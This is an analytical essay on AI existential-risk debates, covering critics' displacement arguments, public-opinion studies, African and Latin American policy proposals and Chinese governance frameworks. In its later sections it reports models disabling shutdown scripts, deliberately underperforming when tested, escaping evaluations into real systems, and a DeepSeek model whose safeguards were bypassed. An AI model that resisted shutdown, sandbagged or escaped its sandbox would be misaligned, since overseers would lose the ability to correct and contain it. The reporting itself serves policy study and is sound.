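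Loi and colleagues also object to the inputs to the calculation. The probabilities come from experts' estimates of something that has never happened, and there is no obvious way to put a number on rights and dignity. Longtermists may also neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make governments worse at cooperating and so could leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues accept that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

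This is a serious objection to longtermism, but many people who fear superintelligence can make their case without appealing to the far future. A 10% chance of extinction, which MIRI asks governments to consider, would mean roughly 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. The dispute is then about whether the probability is anywhere near 10%, which is a question about AI rather than about how to weigh lives.

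Loi and colleagues say that future people matter and that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term dangers seriously, but they reject focusing only on superintelligence. They prefer assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, and investigations of particular systems, such as their own work on chatbots and election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland.

### Who benefits from the warning

According to Loi and colleagues, longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their current business. This fits a company that funds safety research while building ever larger models, but not the training caps and chip limits that MIRI proposes, which would put a frontier company out of business.

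O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires huge investment and little regulation. The essay's best example is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Altman returned after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that conclusion, since it is a reason to distrust any company that promises to restrain itself.

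Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that warnings about AI's existential risk have benefited companies much. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk.) They point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, by playing down risks. They find no evidence that fear of extinction drove investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth.

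Their reply works well for the period after ChatGPT but less well for the years before it, when fear of superintelligence helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies now hold much of the power the critics complain about, so their origins are stronger evidence for the critics' case than anything Altman has said in a speech.

There is also some evidence of influence on government. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the donor had access, but not that any law changed as a result.

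### Colonial history and the origins of the debate

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) go further back in history. They take the idea of "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and others. These patterns affect who holds authority, who profits from whose labour and whose knowledge counts. Colonial empires concentrated power in a metropole, and the periphery was subject to its decisions. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that technology companies now resemble metropoles, with consumers and civil society on the periphery.

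Mohamed and colleagues apply this to the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from a 2017 meeting in California that dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of very general AI. They agree that both issues are critical, but object that the principles did not mention that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first, or address whose values they represented. This objection differs from displacement, because even if concern about autonomous weapons took nothing away from other causes, people far from the fighting could still misjudge who needed protection first. As part of the remedy, Mohamed and colleagues propose "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from those on the periphery.

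In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres examined the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. According to Bareis and colleagues, Gebru and Torres trace talk of existential risk to seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper's subtitle links this "bundle" to eugenics.

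This history cannot show that the argument about misalignment is false. If a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, it would do so whatever its makers or critics had read. The origins of a claim matter more when nobody can check the reasoning behind it. In a frequently cited survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. That estimate has no proof behind it to inspect, so it is reasonable to ask who answered the survey and what they had in common.

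The same question applies to the critics, many of whom work in Western institutions. O'Sullivan teaches in Cork, and Bareis and his colleagues work in Switzerland and Germany. When *Decolonial AI* appeared, Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind and Png was at Oxford, as was Bostrom. If working in the West discredited an argument, it would discredit most of the critics' arguments too. But where people work is a poor guide to what they know. Mohamed is South African, for example, and Gebru grew up in Ethiopia. Mohamed and colleagues also warn against crude divisions such as "West and the rest", and against "speaking for the oppressed".

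### What the review of 81 papers found

The review by Bareis and colleagues is the most systematic study of what academic papers on the subject contain. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and cut the rest to 110 by reading the abstracts and then to 81 by reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one, using a shared coding sheet.

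Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. This is a weakness in those papers, but the arguments of Good and Bostrom avoid it because they depend on what a machine can do, whether or not it is conscious. Calculations about unprecedented events are also very common. One author estimates a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years, while another concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look objective. They found only a few dissenters, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and scarce resources will slow AI's progress.

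Readers can't tell from the review how common each fault is, because it mostly reports its findings as "many" or "some" papers. It also has no comparison group, and papers about biased lending software might ignore the politics of chips just as often. The two databases leave out the blogs, books and commentaries that the reviewers acknowledge dominate this debate, and the search predates all four texts discussed in the previous section. Several of the 81 papers cite a survey in which experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061, which is very late compared with recent forecasts.

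The review also does not measure whether the writing on existential risk that it describes took money or attention from anyone else. Bareis and colleagues say that resources spent on one future are inevitably unavailable for other problems. That is true of a fixed budget, but the total attention people give to AI can grow, for example when a newspaper makes room for a story about extinction by dropping one about football rather than one about AI bias.

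### Testing the displacement claim

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be, though not every survey asked all three questions.

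| Effect of existential-risk headlines on | First survey (3,000 people) | Second survey (3,000) | Third survey (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

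*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third survey did not reproduce it. People in that survey also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

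This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make individuals forget about bias or job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about governments. Participants could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a ministry has to decide where its staff and money go. Participants also answered after a single reading, and all lived in two countries at the centre of the debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

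Other studies suggest that existential risk doesn't dominate public discussion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation. The model's classifications were fairly rough, but not rough enough to explain such a large gap.

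Critics are right that the press neglects environmental harm, which appeared in only 1.9% of the articles. But existential risk also got very little coverage, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for this neglect.

AI safety and AI ethics produce about the same amount of research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords, and counted 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. These totals leave out preprints and don't show what would have happened without the interest in existential risk, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety has crowded out ethics. However, 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

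The critics' best numbers are about private money. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. But work on AI's present effects has wealthy backers too. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on those effects. To show that safety research took money from such work, critics would also have to know where the $336 million would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the money would most likely have gone to malaria programmes and hen welfare rather than to helping content moderators.

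US policy has not consistently put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked, mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's Governor Newsom, by contrast, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

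The claim that talk of existential risk displaces attention to present harms looks most plausible at international meetings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but say this is natural for a global meeting, just as climate summits put global warming before local air pollution. The comparison fails for the harms Png describes, because they also cross borders. An American company may train its model with the help of moderators in a second country and minerals from a third. None of the three governments can regulate the whole chain alone, so it is as suitable a subject for a summit as a dangerous model.

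### Rules that serve both concerns

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction can often support the same law. An essay in TIME points out that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control or copy themselves. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is sceptical of extinction risk, but warns that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions through an ordinary malfunction, without superintelligence. Even O'Sullivan would require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and use international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Some African authors also accept that the catastrophic risk is real. Since the AI agent incidents of 2026, it has been harder to call every failure of control hypothetical.

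A shared law still needs specific provisions for both concerns. An auditor testing whether a model can copy itself has no reason to ask what a contractor pays its moderators unless the law requires it. The separation Roytburg and Miller found makes such gaps more likely, because people who know about one kind of failure seldom work with those who know about the other.

Compute is harder to agree on. The coalitions behind the July 2026 statement want investment in global public compute, while MIRI wants to track AI chips and cap training runs. One possible compromise is public data centres that are large enough for medical or agricultural research, too small to train a frontier model, and open to inspection. Governments would then have to agree on who inspects them and who sets the size limit, and the coalitions would be unlikely to accept a decision made only by the US and China.

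## African and Latin American arguments that superintelligence is their problem too

A small group of researchers, most of them African, think that advanced AI could cause deaths on a vast scale, that their regions would suffer in particular ways, and that their governments have some means of reducing the danger. They disagree with strategists who focus on the US and China and with critics who put present harms first, since both groups mostly think that preventing an AI catastrophe is not a job for countries like Kenya or Brazil.

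### Five routes to influence

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) ask whether countries that look like spectators could affect what happens. All three belonged to the ILINA Program, a Nairobi research group on AI safety. They complain that work on catastrophic risk deals almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe, and point to a 2023 recruitment round in which Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that beat the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position, a definition close to that of superintelligence. They describe five routes to influence but put no probabilities on them.

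A country could matter if someone used its supercomputers to train a dangerous system. By 2023 India had built 18 under a national programme, and the best of them, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Abungu and colleagues call it "fairly likely" that some Global South countries could acquire enough computing power to train highly capable AI, partly because they doubt anyone would bar India from buying the best chips. Their governments could then require developers to report large training runs and to pause them if a model showed dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment.

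The assumption about chips soon looked doubtful. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Brazil and all of Africa. India kept its access only because the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

American companies could also train models in data centres abroad. Abungu and colleagues take 10 megawatts as the minimum size for such a centre and suggest that Amazon's South African centre qualifies because a 10-megawatt solar farm serves it. This inference is loose, since a solar farm's average output is well below its rated peak, and the largest AI data centres now draw hundreds of megawatts. Amazon and Microsoft have each announced plans for more than a gigawatt in India, which is better evidence that companies could train models abroad. Host governments could inspect the centres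 without warning and fine companies that fail to report training runs. But Abungu and colleagues concede that companies have so far preferred to train close to home (OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa), and that American regulation is probably the main way to restrain them.

Their third route is labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces several answers to a prompt and people choose the better ones. A second model learns their preferences and scores the first model's answers during further training. People in poorer countries do much of this work. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, and Kenyan labellers reportedly earned about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages, compulsory psychological support and higher taxes on the contractors. These measures would make RLHF more expensive, and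 so make highly capable AI harder to build. They admit that rich companies might pay the extra cost, and that feedback from AI systems could replace much of the human feedback.

A worse problem is that raising the cost of RLHF could make models less safe. Abungu and colleagues also describe it as arguably the best available method for aligning models, and a company could respond to the higher cost by doing less of it. The company could also hire labellers elsewhere. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, months ahead of schedule, and ChatGPT still came out that November. Better pay and care for labellers are worth having for their own sake, but they look like a poor way to slow the development of superintelligence.

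Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, needs far less hardware. One technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. Abungu and colleagues worry that someone in India or Singapore could turn a safe open-weight model into a dangerous one. Their evidence mostly concerns small models that imitate larger ones, and they accept that many of these copied ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. But anyone who downloads a powerful model already has its abilities and only has to train away its safeguards, so the danger is greater than the imitation experiments suggest. The remedy would be compulsory risk assessments, with official approval before release for the riskiest models. This requires well-resourced regulators, which they say have "never been a strong suit" of most Global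 South countries.

Diplomacy has the longest record. Abungu and colleagues credit non-aligned states with making reviews of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fairer, and India with helping to secure lighter obligations for developing countries in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Their best example is access to medicines. A 1994 trade agreement required World Trade Organization members to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. As AIDS spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health came first. In 2001 the members confirmed that governments could license cheap copies of patented drugs, and in 2003 they let countries without drug factories import such copies.

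Brazil licensed a cheaper AIDS drug in 2007, but Rwanda was the only country to complete an import under the 2003 system in its first two decades. The comparison makes AI diplomacy look more promising than it is. The World Trade Organization decides by consensus, so African governments could delay decisions that richer members wanted, but no body with that rule has authority over frontier AI companies.

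These countries' influence could also make things worse if their governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development. They may then press for weaker international rules and use lax data and labour laws to attract AI companies. Abungu and colleagues therefore want negotiators to include these countries from the start and officials to learn about AI's risks as well as its benefits.

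Much of their technical evidence comes from India and Singapore. Singapore is one of the richest countries, and Abungu's next paper excludes it from the Global South. They cite a 2023 ranking of national AI capacity in which South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd and last. Most African governments had little chance of hosting a frontier training run, so the tools left to them were labour law and diplomacy.

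### Six reasons to care

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, addresses officials who might accept all this and still have more urgent things to do. It sets a lower bar for "highly capable AI" than the 2023 paper did, counting systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks. Abungu and colleagues expected such systems within five to ten years, and they give six reasons for concern.

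The economic argument is probably the most distinctive. Poor countries have often grown by selling cheap labour, in factories and more recently in call centres and IT support. If AI does the work for less, foreign firms will bring it home and automate it, and most of the gains will go to the countries that own the technology. The danger grows as AI moves beyond chatbots, which threaten call-centre jobs in cities like Nairobi. Robots that could sew as well as people would threaten factory jobs too, and with them the whole strategy of growing by selling cheap labour.

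Abungu and colleagues also worry about armed conflict. They expect militias to get AI weapons the way they get other arms, from foreign sponsors, from smugglers or by adapting commercial products, and they mention the drones that outside powers have reportedly sent to both sides in Sudan. They also fear that AI could help dictatorships last longer. An AI system that its owner controls is less likely than a soldier to refuse an order or join a coup, and the courts and civil society groups that might resist are weak in many of these countries.

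They think people in the Global South are easier for AI to manipulate because they trust it more and have on average had less schooling. The evidence on trust is mixed. One of the surveys they use found high trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, all middle-income countries, but the 2021 poll cited by Anthony and colleagues found the most distrust in lower-income countries.

Their fifth reason is cultural. Companies train models mostly on Western text, and the choices of people who rate the models' answers can add bias. One study found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more secular answers than GPT-3 and attributed the shift to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Abungu and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on local data would change a model's basic outlook much.

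The sixth is mass death, possibly human extinction, if a misaligned system seeks power and resists being shut down. Extinction would be equally bad everywhere, but Abungu and colleagues say it would be particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die because of technology that other countries built mainly for their own benefit. They add that extinction would violate the duty to care for future generations found in many of these societies' traditions.

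So only one of the paper's reasons depends on losing control of AI, and that reason applies to every region. The reasons specific to the Global South would hold even if AI stayed under human control. This weakens the paper as a case for a distinct regional stake in superintelligence, but it may make the paper more useful to a government, because a minister who doubts that AI will ever seek power still has five reasons to follow what frontier companies are building.

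Abungu and colleagues do not think national rules will be enough, because users can get round a ban with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the models may be in another country. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. Brazil's data protection authority came close in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. Although the case concerned privacy rather than catastrophe, it shows that a regulator in the Global South can change how a frontier company trains its models.

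The paper ends by recommending that governments appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, include its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press Western governments and the leading companies.

A senior state attorney at Rwanda's justice ministry argues in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times that developing countries should join the debate now, but should confront the ways AI already excludes people before turning to threats to humanity's future. In one of the attorney's examples, a West African family needs a loan for a funeral. A credit system trained on Western habits may treat the expense as reckless, although the family's community considers it an obligation. Another example is the Kinyarwanda word *gukora*, "to work", which was a euphemism for killing during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. An AI system assisting a court could badly misread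 the evidence if it did not account for this meaning.

### An African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, try to cover both kinds of concern. The paper has 25 authors, including Abungu and Adan, and its definition of AI safety extends to existential risks. It sorts the dangers into the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs:

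- Malicious use includes police surveillance in Uganda, AI-written comments on Ghana's presidential election, voice-cloning fraud against users of mobile money, and propaganda by armed groups.
- Malfunction includes medical tools that fail when the electricity does, and models that work badly because developers trained them on European and American data.
- Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced jobs, water use in places prone to drought, and electronic waste, of which an estimated 15,000 tons goes to a single dump in Accra.

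Segun and colleagues also treat dependence on foreign companies as a safety problem. They cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and a $1 billion project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They blame American and Chinese firms alike.

"Loss of control" appears in one of the agenda's headings, but the text under it covers drones that harm civilians, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and insurgents who might capture military AI from an army base. These are real ways to lose control of a weapon, and they are a practical concern in the Sahel. But the agenda has little on the different problem of a system that resists correction by its own developers. It accepts existential risk in principle but is almost entirely about other things.

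Its most striking figure is that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from an index compiled by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation where several of the authors work. Countries qualified with evidence of a government policy, a government action or work by a group outside government. Only Kenya had all three, and part of its evidence was a plan that called for a future AI strategy.

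The threshold was therefore low, and few countries met it. But the data run only from November 2021 to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so they leave out the African Union's 2024 strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework. The figure is probably too low for today. It also doesn't measure preparation for superintelligence, because a country could qualify through work on accurate medical software.

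Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Base AI safety policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute.
3. Teach the public, students and officials about AI and its risks.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

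Segun and colleagues want the forum to draft model laws, publish a yearly report on incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

### What has happened since

The most visible progress has been on the institute. In late September 2025 the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened as a joint project of the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town, as Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The Global Center reports that the hub has a multi-year grant from a Canadian and British programme. The hub is a university research centre, not the continental body with testing powers that the agenda describes. The Global Center has also launched a free online course on responsible AI, which fits the third step.

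Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which Abungu wrote with Joanna Wiaterek and Chinasa Okolo in May 2025, had already proposed a more official model. A working group of the new Africa AI Council would set up a permanent regional task force. The council grew out of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 governments, so a task force under it would have better access to ministers than a university does.

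Two African governments have set up AI bodies. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Rwanda would be the first African country with an institution devoted entirely to AI. That agency covers AI in general, whereas Eswatini's new centre focuses on safety. *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the national standards authority and a partner organisation launched the centre in Mbabane on 27 October 2026 to help Africans assess and certify AI systems. The centre's laboratory for testing systems against local conditions is still only a proposal.

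Superintelligence is a small part of this activity. At a February 2026 roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said Africa should avoid AI that creates dependence, AI that extracts African data while the value goes elsewhere, and "digital neocolonialism". Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* does mention superintelligence and the calls for a pause, as reasons the world needs common rules.

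### Latin America

Latin American governments have approached AI mainly through ethics and rights. Okolo and Raji trace the region's joint work to the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, which recognises the need to reduce risks but doesn't sort them into levels. A Brazilian bill has categories for "excessive" and "high" risk and requires an assessment before a system reaches the market. A Chilean bill has four risk levels and would apply to systems operating in Chile even if a company deployed them from abroad.

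Both bills classify AI largely by what people use it for. This works well for software that ranks job applicants, but a frontier model could escape during testing, before it has any users. The version that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 partly addresses this problem with extra duties for general-purpose systems that pose "systemic risk". But it defines that risk in terms of harm to fundamental rights, so a regulator worried about loss of control would have to argue that the definition covers it.

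Some Latin American researchers have written about the extreme cases. In "Singularity and Coordination Problems" (2021), the Brazilian philosophers Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira reviewed research on AI safety and concluded from the COVID-19 pandemic that humanity's biggest weakness in managing existential risks is its inability to coordinate. This lesson only partly applies to superintelligence, because a new virus can emerge almost anywhere, whereas a superintelligence could for now come from only a few companies.

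Latin American governments have been bolder about weapons. In February 2023, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, that called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty to limit autonomy in weapons systems, so that people would keep meaningful control over the use of force. This aim is narrower than controlling a superintelligence, but the states were asking for binding law on machines that act without human control nine months before the Bletchley summit.

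### Which routes need Washington or Beijing

Abungu and colleagues show that several kinds of country could affect the development of dangerous AI. A harder test is whether a government could do so against the wishes of the United States, China or their companies. The table applies this test to the five routes from 2023 and to a sixth that Brazil used against Meta.

| Route | What a government can do alone | What it needs from others |
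|---|---|---|
| Domestic supercomputers | Set conditions for using them | Chips that the United States could refuse to export |
| Foreign companies' data centres | Refuse permission, inspect, impose fines | A company that wants to train there |
| Data labelling | Raise wages and taxes | Companies that cannot easily hire elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning | Require tests and approval at home | Limits on the weights that developers publish |
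| Treaties | Form a bloc or a regional agreement | Consent from the states where frontier companies work |
| Access to customers and their data | Suspend a product or a use of data | A company that values the market |

Governments can pass the laws in the middle column without anyone's permission, but most of these laws would only move the activity elsewhere. If Kenya taxes data labelling, the work can go to the Philippines, and if South Africa demands inspections, Amazon can train its models in Ohio. A government gains leverage by refusing only when a company has few alternatives. Places with plenty of spare electricity may come to have that leverage.

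Fine-tuning is different because stopping one dangerous project in Bengaluru is useful even if others continue elsewhere. Indian regulators could stop such a project without help from Washington, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from publishing the next model.

Large countries' most promising route is to use access to their markets as leverage. Meta complied in Brazil because Brazil is one of its biggest markets, and Malawi could not have made it comply. An African Union forum that negotiated for 55 states might have enough leverage, provided its members kept negotiating together when a company offered one of them a data centre.

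Latin America also offers a precedent for acting first. In 1967, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, its governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from the region. All five recognised nuclear powers later promised in a protocol not to use or threaten to use them against the treaty's members. An equivalent for AI might be a regional ban on training runs above a certain size. It would keep companies from moving to the region to escape stricter rules at home, but it would not protect its members if a system trained elsewhere, such as in a Texas data centre, escaped.

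Countries can already suffer from such failures without building or hosting anything. Görgen describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If a close American ally had to wait that long, Paraguay or Zambia could hardly expect to be told sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which would decide how companies report incidents.

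Governments could act without waiting for that body. Abungu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many Global South countries, such as Kenya, already have cybersecurity laws that require even fairly small organisations to report incidents. Legislators could extend these laws to AI developers, requiring them to tell a government within a day or two that an agent has entered its systems. A company with no customers in the country could ignore the rule, but OpenAI has users almost everywhere. A reporting law would give more governments early evidence that developers were losing control, though it would not prevent a superintelligence.

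## Chinese positions on advanced AI and loss of control

Any deal between the US and China would depend on what people in China believe about superintelligence, and they disagree much as Americans do. The government plans for loss of control but puts economic development first. Several of the country's best-known computer scientists have warned of catastrophe since 2023. Chinese AI companies have signed safety pledges but published little about how they keep them. Some commentators dismiss talk of superintelligence as American marketing.

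### The government's framework

The most detailed official Chinese account of loss of control is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It has published a version of the framework every September since 2024, and the wording on loss of control has become more concrete each time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the first two versions.

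| Version | Main additions on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI shows signs of speeding up its own development; some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests |

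The 2026 version divides risks into flaws in the technology, dangers from its use and wider effects on society. TC260 puts escape from human control in the last group, but treats several of the behaviours that could lead to it as flaws in present models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did badly when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example fits a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which suggests that Chinese regulators are learning from American failures.

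In the preface, TC260 says people should watch whether self-improving AI will develop faster than humans can foresee or control. This is a cautious version of Good's argument from 1965. But TC260 also calls innovation the first priority, and proposes research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risk without setting any. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. A laboratory could therefore ignore the passages on deception without breaking the law.

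Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are more specific. Under them, according to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Anthropic advocates putting independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, but its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

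Chinese officials and their advisers differ on how high a priority the danger should be. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans could lose control of human-level AI but gave the risk a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely to happen soon. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Almost everyone shares that goal and the dispute is over how hard it will be to achieve, so his remark could support either urgent action or a low priority. A 2026 CNA report finds that most Chinese policymakers think AI is powerful but governable.

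### What official "safety" includes

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for much more than loss of control. TC260's list of AI risks includes unlawful output, which in China includes political speech that the Communist Party forbids. The 2026 version of the list also covers emotional dependence on robots and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. Concordia AI's safety briefing *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers both companion apps and autonomous agents.

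*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by the Carnegie Endowment scholars Sheehan and Singer (2025), found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the 2025 version of the framework, alongside the Party's unwavering focus on "information content". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang sees these goals as belonging together, but a foreign reader who wants to prevent extinction and opposes censorship has to separate them, and cannot assume that every Chinese commitment to "safety" is a commitment to prevent an AI takeover.

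Strict control of political content doesn't make a model safe in other ways. An early DeepSeek model's safeguards were easy to bypass, and it reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine, according to a January 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment. The censorship system could still be useful, because Chinese companies already have to assess chatbots and register them with the regulator before public release. Officials could add tests for dangerous abilities to that process, but the tests would have to start before registration to catch a model escaping during training.

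### The Action Plan and the Shanghai organisation

China's international proposals are mostly about development. In July 2025 the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with sections on infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for poorer countries, as well as safety. The safety section calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and joint emergency responses. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes the plan's proposals as detailed but says it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

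The government's newer plan, published at the 2026 conference, has eight parts. A weekly bulletin from China's engineering centre for industrial control security (2026) lists them: data, affordable computing power, open-source software, applications, training, common standards, cooperation on safety and the ethical use of AI. Loss of control could come under one or two of these headings, but most of the plan doesn't depend on the idea of superintelligence.

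Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the 2025 conference, as Fudan University recorded. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

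The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Ethiopia, Cameroon, Indonesia and Pakistan. The United States did not sign. In September, Singapore was still considering an invitation, and TC260 was already recommending the organisation as a forum for agreeing common rules.

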